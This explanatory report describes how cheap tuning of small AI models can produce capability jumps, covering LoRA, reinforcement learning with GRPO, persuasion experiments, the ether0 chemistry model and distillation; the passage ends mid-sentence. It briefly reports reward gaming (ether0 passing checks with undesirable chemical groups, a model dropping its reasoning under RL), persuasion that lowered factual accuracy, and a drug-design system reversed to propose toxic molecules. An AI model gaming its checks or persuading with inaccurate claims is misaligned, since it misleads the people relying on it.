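# Capability jumps from tuning modest AI systems in unanticipated ways

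## What is a capability jump from tuning?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, shifted people's political opinions by about 6 percentage points. The shift rose to about 9 points when a tuned copy of the much larger GPT-4o picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies at every turn. This made the small model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o itself.

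A capability jump is a gain in some ability far larger than the earlier trend, or the forecasts people made beforehand, would have suggested. Tuning is any comparatively cheap change that someone makes to an AI system after it exists, in order to improve what it does. Usually that means further training. A search over the system's settings counts too, and so does a trained selector like the one in the persuasion study, which left Llama itself alone. (Further training of Llama on successful dialogues brought no significant gain in persuasiveness.)

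Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a wide range of actors could extend the abilities of frontier models by tuning them, "potentially in unanticipated ways". The argument probably applies more strongly to modest systems, meaning those well behind the best of their time in size, training cost or general ability, because many of them are free to download and some run on a laptop. Tuning also matters more than it used to. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of this year's international scientific report, gains in AI ability come increasingly from refinement after the main training run.

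### Weights, pre-training and base models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this mostly by multiplying by matrices, which are large grids of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion of them.

Pre-training sets the values of a model's weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and uses calculus to adjust each weight so that the actual token becomes slightly more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, this process was repeated over about 15.6 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not consistently answer questions or follow instructions.

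Tuning starts from a pretrained model, or from one that its developer has already tuned, and uses far less data than pretraining. For example, GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that researchers often use for tuning, has 7,500 training examples.

### Two ways to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired output. The arithmetic is that of pre-training, applied to chosen examples. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

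$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the loss, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 100% adds nothing. So training pushes the model towards reproducing the example token by token, including its incidental wording.

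Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the scorer is an automatic check, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

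where $y$ is now the model's own attempt and $R(y)$ its reward. A common refinement subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all four fail, everything comes to zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model already solves now and then.

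### LoRA

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this that has since become standard. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains a small add-on:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

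$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before tuning. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the tuned model run as fast as the original.

For each $d \times k$ matrix, LoRA with rank $r$ trains $r(d + k)$ numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as an example. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA would then train 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or roughly 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

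This mainly saves memory. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though GPT-3 was a frontier model at the time and so is only a comparison here. Training speed rose much less, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, because the whole model still has to run at every step.

In exchange for this saving, $BA$ can express only simple changes to a matrix. Hu and colleagues guessed that simple changes would be enough for most tasks, and *LoRA Without Regret*, a later set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, largely supports this. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples. It fell behind when there was more data than the add-on could absorb, and in some settings when each training step averaged over many examples. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even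 at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards supply. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers, using a variant of LoRA that trains a few multipliers for fixed random matrices and shares those multipliers across the model's layers. With 13 trained numbers, 26 bytes in all, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91%. Qwen is a favourable case. Its pre-training may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more trained numbers to do as well.

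### Three routes to a jump

All tuning has a target, which is the task or score it is meant to improve, and a method, which is the procedure used to improve it. A capability jump can come from the target, the method, or something else.

A jump may come from applying a method that already works to a new target. The persuasion study is roughly an example. Training a model to score replies was ordinary practice by 2025, and the researchers added tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how far each had moved someone's opinion. When the method already exists, the timing of a jump depends mostly on when somebody decides to try it and whether they can find something to score.

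A jump can also come from using a better tuning method on a familiar task. With 13 trained parameters, the same Qwen model scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. Gains of this sort are the easiest to compare with a trend because there is usually a history of earlier scores on the same task.

Sometimes the gain is in a domain that the tuning did not target. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on persuasive dialogues, persuasiveness barely changed, but the share of accurate claims rose by almost five percentage points. That gain is far too small to call a jump, and the larger of the two models was not a modest system. But the researchers found it only because they were checking facts for another reason, and a bigger side effect could go unnoticed without such a check.

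### Four conditions for a clear case

A clear case of a capability jump from tuning meets four conditions: the system was modest, the change took few resources, the gain was large, and nobody had forecast it. Many impressive tuning results are not jumps from modest systems. The conditions are this report's own, and each has borderline cases.

Whether an AI system counts as modest depends on the date. By the estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues use, Llama-3.1-8B took about a fiftieth as much computation to train as GPT-4o, so it counts as modest. But their selector was a version of GPT-4o, and a small model that relies on a large one while it runs is only partly modest. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, when a large model only supplied the training data.

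The cost of tuning is easier to define if only computation is counted. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They left out human labour, which can be the larger expense when a new target needs new data. *Tina*, a study of very small reasoning models, gives a very clear example of a modest model tuned cheaply. It used reinforcement learning with LoRA to raise the reasoning performance of a model with 1.5 billion weights by more than 20%, at a tiny fraction of what comparable models had cost to tune.

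"Nobody had forecast it" can mean two things. People may have predicted a small gain and seen a large one, which is good evidence of surprise. Or nobody may have made a prediction because nobody had asked for one. The second case is much more common with new targets, and it is weaker evidence of surprise, since an expert asked the day before the result might have predicted it correctly.

### Years of earlier progress

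Whether a gain is large enough to be a jump depends on how much progress was expected. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a bit over five years in 2007.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Some quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, five years have passed, and the jump is therefore 95 years:

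$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* applied the measure to historical technologies and classified jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of more than 100 years as large.

The size of the jump in years depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. If the same quantity had been growing by a steady third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at a level of 600, the jump would equal about 81 years of progress. AI Impacts lets researchers choose the curve using their judgement, requires at least two earlier points, and calls a jump robust only if it clearly departs from an established trend. This last condition matters because it is unsurprising for a new point to miss a line drawn through scattered data.

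AI benchmarks fit this scheme badly. Most are new, and most have a maximum score. If results on a test scored from 0 to 100 had been rising by 10 points a year, even a jump from zero to a perfect score would equal only ten years of progress. The starting score can also be unreliable. In a second set of runs, on harder training problems, Morris and colleagues list the same untuned Qwen model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they took from earlier work, and at 91.8% after tuning 13 numbers. The gain from tuning 13 numbers was therefore either fifteen points or fewer than four, depending on the set of runs. Differences in prompting or scoring probably explain most of the gap, but anyone who quotes the fifteen-point gain should know about the other result.

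A harder problem arises when nobody had worked on the task before. AI Impacts give the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula. They set such cases aside as common and uninteresting, and argue that if a new thing is important, some broader measure will already have a history. For persuasion by chatbot, that measure might be the cost of changing one voter's mind by any means, including leaflets and canvassers. Using a broader measure is good advice where the data exist, but AI Impacts concede that they may not have looked properly at very broad measures. A broad average can also hide a narrow change that matters a lot to the people it affects.

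A model usually has some ability at a task before it is tuned. Llama, for example, could already move opinions by 6 points before anyone tried to make it more persuasive. Comparing the tuned model with that earlier score shows how much tuning helped, but a single earlier score doesn't show how fast the ability was already improving, so it can't be used to work out how many years early the gain arrived. For a new target, the main way to tell a jump from an ordinary improvement is therefore to compare the result with forecasts written down beforehand.

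## What happens when an existing model is tuned for a task nobody had tried?

Forecasts rarely exist for a new tuning target, so researchers usually compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning and with a much larger model that has had no training for the task. The second comparison favours the small model because only the small model was tuned for the task.

### Four steps

Retargeting a model means choosing a score, gathering examples or writing an automatic check, training briefly, and testing on cases held back from training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a particularly simple version of these steps in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They wanted a small language model to predict, before anyone ran an experiment, which of two research ideas would work better.

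Mule and colleagues based their score on leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their results on a standard test. Given descriptions of the test and two ideas, the model predicts which idea will rank higher. Language models often favour the first option, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that answers at random each time gets 25%, while one that picks an idea at random but gives the same one both times gets 50%.

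They took their examples from the language-processing leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that has since shut down. A language model summarised each idea from the paper that introduced it, leaving out the results. The researchers then checked the test summaries by hand and corrected or removed those with mistakes (about 8%) or gaps (about 4%). This produced 11,488 pairs of ideas with a known winner.

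They set aside 869 pairs for the test and used LoRA to train the model in a single pass through most of the others, teaching it to output only the label of the winner. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets. The same idea turns up in many pairs, so a model could otherwise have done well just by memorizing which ideas tend to win.

Before tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 20%, or 25% when it reasoned first, which is no better than chance. After tuning, it scored 77.1%. GPT-5, a frontier model included for comparison, scored 57.65% at low reasoning effort and 61.1% at high effort without tuning. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 30% to 56.5%, just below GPT-5's low-effort score, so only one of the two small models that Mule and colleagues tried beat GPT-5.

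Some of the rise from 20% to 77% came from consistency. The untuned Qwen often changed its answer when the ideas swapped places, while the tuned one gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. But consistency alone would have raised its score to only about 50%, so it must also have learned something about the ideas. Some of what it learned may be shallow, such as a preference for newer ideas, which are usually better. On the easiest pairs, most of the tuned models did better when the newer idea was the winner.

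The researchers also tried reinforcement learning to get the model to give reasons, with a reward that depended on the answer and the format. Training on the right answers alone reached 72.7%, but partway through the model stopped writing any reasoning. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. They got readable reasons only by first showing the model some worked examples, and that version reached 71.35%.

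### Persuading people about politics

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people for ratings, because no program can check whether a conversation has changed someone's mind. Their study, published in *Science* in December 2025, consisted of three experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the policy again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group talked with an AI about a harmless topic, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

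The first experiment produced 56,283 conversations, which the researchers then used as training data. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from the text up to each turn. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, to keep it from relying on accidental features of the data. The result was a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output.

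In the second experiment, the reward model chose among the draft replies at every turn. The table gives the resulting shifts in opinion, in percentage points. The four larger models listed below Llama-3.1-8B are included for comparison.

| Model | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
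| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues put the gain from post-training, which means any training after pre-training, at up to 51%. This matches the first row of the table, where 8.97 divided by 5.93 is 1.51, so the figure compares Llama-3.1-8B with itself, not with larger models. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-405B gained 28%, while the three GPT models showed no detectable gain. In a third experiment, which used only leading commercial models and twenty candidate replies per turn, the average gain was 0.8 points. The researchers suspect that heavily tuned commercial models write similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

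The small model's low starting point also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues tuned the base Llama model for conversation themselves, on 100,000 public dialogues, instead of using Meta's chat version, so that all the open models would have the same preparation. Developers seem to do this tuning better. In the first experiment, the developer's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B moved opinions by 8.7 points, and the researchers' version by 6.3. If Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B would also have beaten 5.93, ordinary chat tuning could have supplied part of the 51%.

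With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B clearly beat the plain Llama-3.1-405B, which took about fifty times as much computation to train. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (8.1 to 9.9 points for Llama and 7.3 to 9.8 for GPT-4o), so the result is best described as a tie. GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o both scored well above it, with the latter reaching 11.8 points in the third experiment.

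Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across the two Llama models, the reward model increased the number of checkable claims by a little over one per conversation and lowered the share of accurate ones by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones.

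It is unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary life. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so participants were not just giving answers to please the researchers. But they were paid to take part, and people may not otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

Collecting the data probably cost the most, since repeating the work from scratch would take tens of thousands of participants. But the method may have room to improve. Each set of candidate replies came from a single persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect the reward model would have worked better if it could choose between strategies.

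### Designing molecules

Answers in chemistry are much easier to score. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that answers questions with molecules. The researchers, at FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that builds AI for science, had noticed that the leading language models of early 2025 outscored human experts on chemistry exams but were bad at handling actual molecules. *ether0* (2025), the announcement of the model, gives miscounted oxygen atoms and implausible ring structures as examples. They reasoned that if a model already holds so much chemical knowledge, a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make it useful for working with molecules.

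Researchers trained Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion weights that anyone can download, on 577,790 chemistry tasks. These include proposing a molecule with a given formula, finding the structure that belongs to a chemical name, predicting the product of a reaction, and changing a molecule so that it dissolves more easily. The model writes its answer in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text.

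For many of these tasks, an ordinary program can check the answer, for example by counting atoms. Others need a second trained model to score the answer. For example, nobody can measure the solubility of a proposed molecule without making it, so a model has to predict it, and the reward is only as accurate as that prediction. For properties that no model predicts well, such as scent, Narayanan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with answers from laboratory measurements.

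The training had four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, and the researchers kept its wrong answers too, because at this stage they only wanted to teach the form of a reasoned answer.
2. Reinforcement learning of seven separate copies, each on one group of related tasks.
3. Supervised fine-tuning of a single model on 186,010 responses collected from those seven.
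4. Reinforcement learning of that model on all the tasks together.

This brief tuning still took a lot of computing. The last stage alone used 384 of Nvidia's H100 processors for four days, or nearly 37,000 processor-hours. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a company or a well-funded laboratory easily could.

On every type of task with an open answer, ether0 scored higher than the general models in the comparison, which included versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1, and higher than two models built for chemistry. It also beat the average score of four human experts, but these contractors could use only a drawing program, whereas a working chemist would normally look things up in databases or on the internet.

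ether0 did less well on multiple-choice questions, getting 50.1% right while o1 got 52.2%. With one worked example in the prompt, ether0 overtook all the frontier models tested. Narayanan and colleagues think open-answer questions suit reinforcement learning better because there were more of them and many have several correct solutions, so the model could explore without memorising.

The most informative comparison is with the Molecular Transformer, a small network built only to predict the products of reactions. Trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, it scored 64.1% on ether0's test, while ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. When the researchers retrained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on ether0's set of about 60,000 reactions, it never got above 30%. So the general model needed far fewer chemistry examples than the specialised one. But ether0 had already been trained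 on an enormous amount of text, some of it about chemistry, which the 46,000 examples don't include.

On one task, training started without worked examples, and the model got every attempt wrong for the first 100 steps. It then found a few correct answers by chance and improved from there. This bears on the long-running dispute over whether tuning can teach a model something new or only bring out what it already has.

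ether0 paid for its specialisation. It can no longer hold a conversation, and its training did not cover the use of outside tools, which Mistral-Small could do and which many chemists' workflows depend on. It does poorly on ChemBench, a standard chemistry exam, and has trouble recalling the common names of compounds. Narayanan and colleagues do not expect it to work well in inorganic chemistry, because they trained it almost entirely on organic molecules. They also had to screen out answers that met the stated conditions but contained undesirable chemical groups, and later gave a bonus for avoiding them. An automatic check rewards whatever passes it, as in the study of research ideas.

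### Reversing the score

When a program computes the score that guides an AI system, someone can reverse that score. Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a system that their company used to propose new drugs. The system normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They reversed that objective, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as toxic.

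Nobody made or tested any of these molecules in that study. The 40,000 are predictions, and an unknown share of them would be wrong, impossible to make, or both, so the count is weak evidence of what the system could do. It is better evidence about timing. The system could have run the search in reverse all along, but the researchers, who had worked on drug discovery for years, said the idea had not occurred to them until a conference invited them to talk about misuse. FutureHouse took the possibility of misuse seriously enough to train ether0 to refuse requests for internationally controlled compounds.

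### What these tasks have in common

In all of these cases, once the researchers had built a way to score attempts, scoring one more took almost no effort. This seems almost necessary, since training needs thousands of scored attempts or labelled examples. Other recent work fits this pattern. *SciDesignBench* (2026), a collection of scientific design problems, used simulators for scoring, and training against them raised Qwen3-8B from 42% to 59% on fitting molecules to a target and from 24% to 36% on planning drug doses. *GIANTS* (2026) rewarded a model for predicting research insights that closely resembled those scientists later published. A tuned model with 4 billion weights beat the commercial models it was compared with, according to two different AI judges. Resemblance to a published insight is a looser standard than a correct atom count, and a model might learn to produce insights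 that only sound right.

Pre-training had probably also exposed the models to relevant material, since political argument, chemistry papers and machine-learning research are all plentiful online. Two results suggest that this matters a great deal. The Molecular Transformer scored poorly when it had to learn from ether0's reactions alone, and Qwen and Llama ended up twenty points apart after identical training on research ideas. Qwen's pre-training may have included some of the papers whose results it was later asked to predict. Its chance-level score before tuning shows that it could not simply recall those results on request, but tuning might have made them easier to recall.

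Finally, few people had worked on these tasks before, which kept the starting scores low. Models that perform at chance or have only rudimentary chat tuning have a lot of room to improve. Where developers had already put in much effort, as with the GPT models in the persuasion study, the same reward model added little or nothing. All three features also appear in older examples such as Codex, which OpenAI tuned to write code, and a version of GPT-2 that learned chess.

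These features describe successes, and people who tune a small model for a new task and see no improvement usually don't publish the result. So the list may fairly describe what a large gain needs, but it doesn't show how often a task with all three features would produce one.

### Smaller gains and failures

Many attempts end in an ordinary improvement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports relative gains of 10–15% from tuning a model with 30 billion weights to write research plans. That brought it level with the much larger Grok-4-Thinking, but GPT-5-Thinking remained far ahead. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that tuning a model with 49 billion weights on material about nuclear fusion raised its score on a 250-question test by 10.7 points, from roughly 30 to roughly 40 out of 100. Without special training in fusion, the best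 general model in the comparison scored 69.2 and the fourth-best scored 58.3.

Some attempts make a model worse. In *CollabSciReM* (2026), researchers tuned small Llama and Qwen models for scientific conversation. At 3 billion weights, every tuned version did worse than its starting model on TheoremQA, which tests the ability to apply theorems. The tuned versions with 7 and 8 billion weights also did worse. Scores rose on some multiple-choice tests, but these gains are doubtful. Llama went from 16.8% to 23.2% on graduate-level science questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. A score below chance usually means that the scoring program could not read many of the answers because of their format. The researchers attribute part of the improvement on another test to better formatting.

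In the study of research ideas, the tuned Qwen's sixteen-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared on ideas from outside language processing. Mule and colleagues collected 705 more pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. The tuned Qwen, which had scored 77.1% on the original test, got 45.7% on these, and GPT-5 at high effort got 46.0%. The best version trained with reinforcement learning reached 49.1%, a three-point lead that could easily be chance with so few pairs. The tuning still carried over to some extent, since untuned Qwen scored only 3.6%, or 12.6% with reasoning. On another team's set of 1,750 pairs, also from a range of fields, the same reinforcement-learning version scored 67.5%. How well the skill transfers therefore seems to depend heavily on how the test pairs were chosen, and the sixteen-point lead applies only to the kind of leaderboard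 the model trained on.

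## How much can a better training method get out of the same model?

Some of the largest gains from tuning have come when someone found a better way to train for a task that developers had worked on for years. The best evidence comes from cases where several teams tuned the same base model in different ways and tested it on the same problems.

### Training on human preferences

By 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many language tasks, but like other base models it often needed a carefully worded prompt or a few solved examples in front of the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned models of the same design with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights to follow instructions. They called the results InstructGPT. The training had three stages:

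1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

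The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had solved examples. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training.

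The training also aimed to produce answers that people preferred, and the judges had helped to supply the training data. But contractors who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Factual accuracy improved too. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the third stage.

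Developers have kept improving such procedures. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model. Its developers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 between the first and second versions while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

### Replacing the judge with an automatic check

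Human preferences are expensive to collect and, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes, subjective. Mathematics problems with known answers can be graded without human judgement. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the R1 models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using such automatic grading. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program scores a group of answers to the same problem, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the model's code against test cases. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group, and uses the advantage in place of the raw reward.

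The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 8 are wrong or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

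Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, but when seven of the eight are right, each gets +0.38.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. One is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The other limits how much the model can gain from making an answer more likely:

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

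Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good answer that has already become 20% more likely is not reinforced further until the model writes a new group of answers.

InstructGPT used an older algorithm, PPO, which usually trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation but isn't necessarily more accurate. The supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports a comparison on a 16-billion-weight model in which PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful adjustment.

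### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues applied GRPO to a base model without first showing it any examples of reasoning. They tested the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students, all with whole-number answers. Training raised the average score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

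The base model was too large to count as a modest system, so this is a frontier comparison. It had 671 billion weights and used 37 billion of them for each token. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in all. According to the supplement, this took 101,000 processor-hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

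Some of the gain came from the model writing more before it answered. Its responses grew longer as training went on, and its score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. But more computation per problem doesn't help every model this much. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, which had no such training, raised its score on the same exam only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

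R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and followed formatting instructions poorly. DeepSeek added further rounds of training on examples and reinforcement learning to produce the final R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The extra stages improved mathematics only a little, but they raised the score on a test of instruction-following from 46.6% to 83.3%.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

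DeepSeek also compared two ways of training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other method was distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The same base model scored 72.6% after only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

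Distillation worked on much smaller models too. A version with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The small model doesn't have to find a correct solution by itself, because each training example spells out the solution token by token. Small models now often learn to reason this way. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights learned from the two largest models in the series to reason before answering.

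However, distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and the small model's training cost doesn't include the cost of training the stronger one. Distillation also requires larger changes to the weights. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance.

### A thousand examples

Distillation can work with far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning on each. They narrowed these to 1,000 by removing badly formatted examples and most questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drawing from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning.

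Tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then made the tuned model reason for longer by blocking its attempts to stop and adding the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers.

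The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Picking 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement. Correctness seems to have mattered less, since only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as a sign that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights", though it is still disputed whether such training creates ability.

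*LIMO* (2025) makes a similar case for tuning on about a thousand well-chosen examples. Interconnects agrees that a few examples can change a model a great deal, but argues that such papers mislead casual readers because better data could do much more. The scores of other 32-billion-weight Qwen models support this. One tuned on 17,000 examples scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's version, tuned on 800,000, scored 72.6%. A thousand examples therefore produced much of the available gain, but not all of it.

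### One small model, five scores

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model from September 2024 with 1.5 billion weights, shows most clearly how much the training procedure matters. DeepSeek used it for its smallest distilled model. Several projects, including DeepScaleR and *R^3* (2026), then applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's version. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, tuned the original base model in their own way to produce VibeThinker-1.5B.

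| Tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 score (%) | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | – |
| Distillation from R1 | 28.9 | Not stated |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 43.1 | $4,500 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (*R^3*) | 47.5 | Not stated |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 80.3 | $7,800 |

VibeThinker-1.5B slightly outscored the original R1, which has more than 400 times as many weights and cost $294,000 to tune. It also scored higher on AIME 2025, with 74.4% to R1's 70.0%.

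Xu and colleagues changed both stages of the usual training. During supervised fine-tuning, developers normally keep the version of the model that is most often right on its first try. Xu and colleagues instead kept the versions with the highest pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. They did this separately for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, then averaged the weights of the four selected versions. They wanted to give reinforcement learning a wide range of solutions to select from.

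In the reinforcement learning stage, they used GRPO but multiplied each advantage by a weight that depends on $p$, the share of correct answers in the group:

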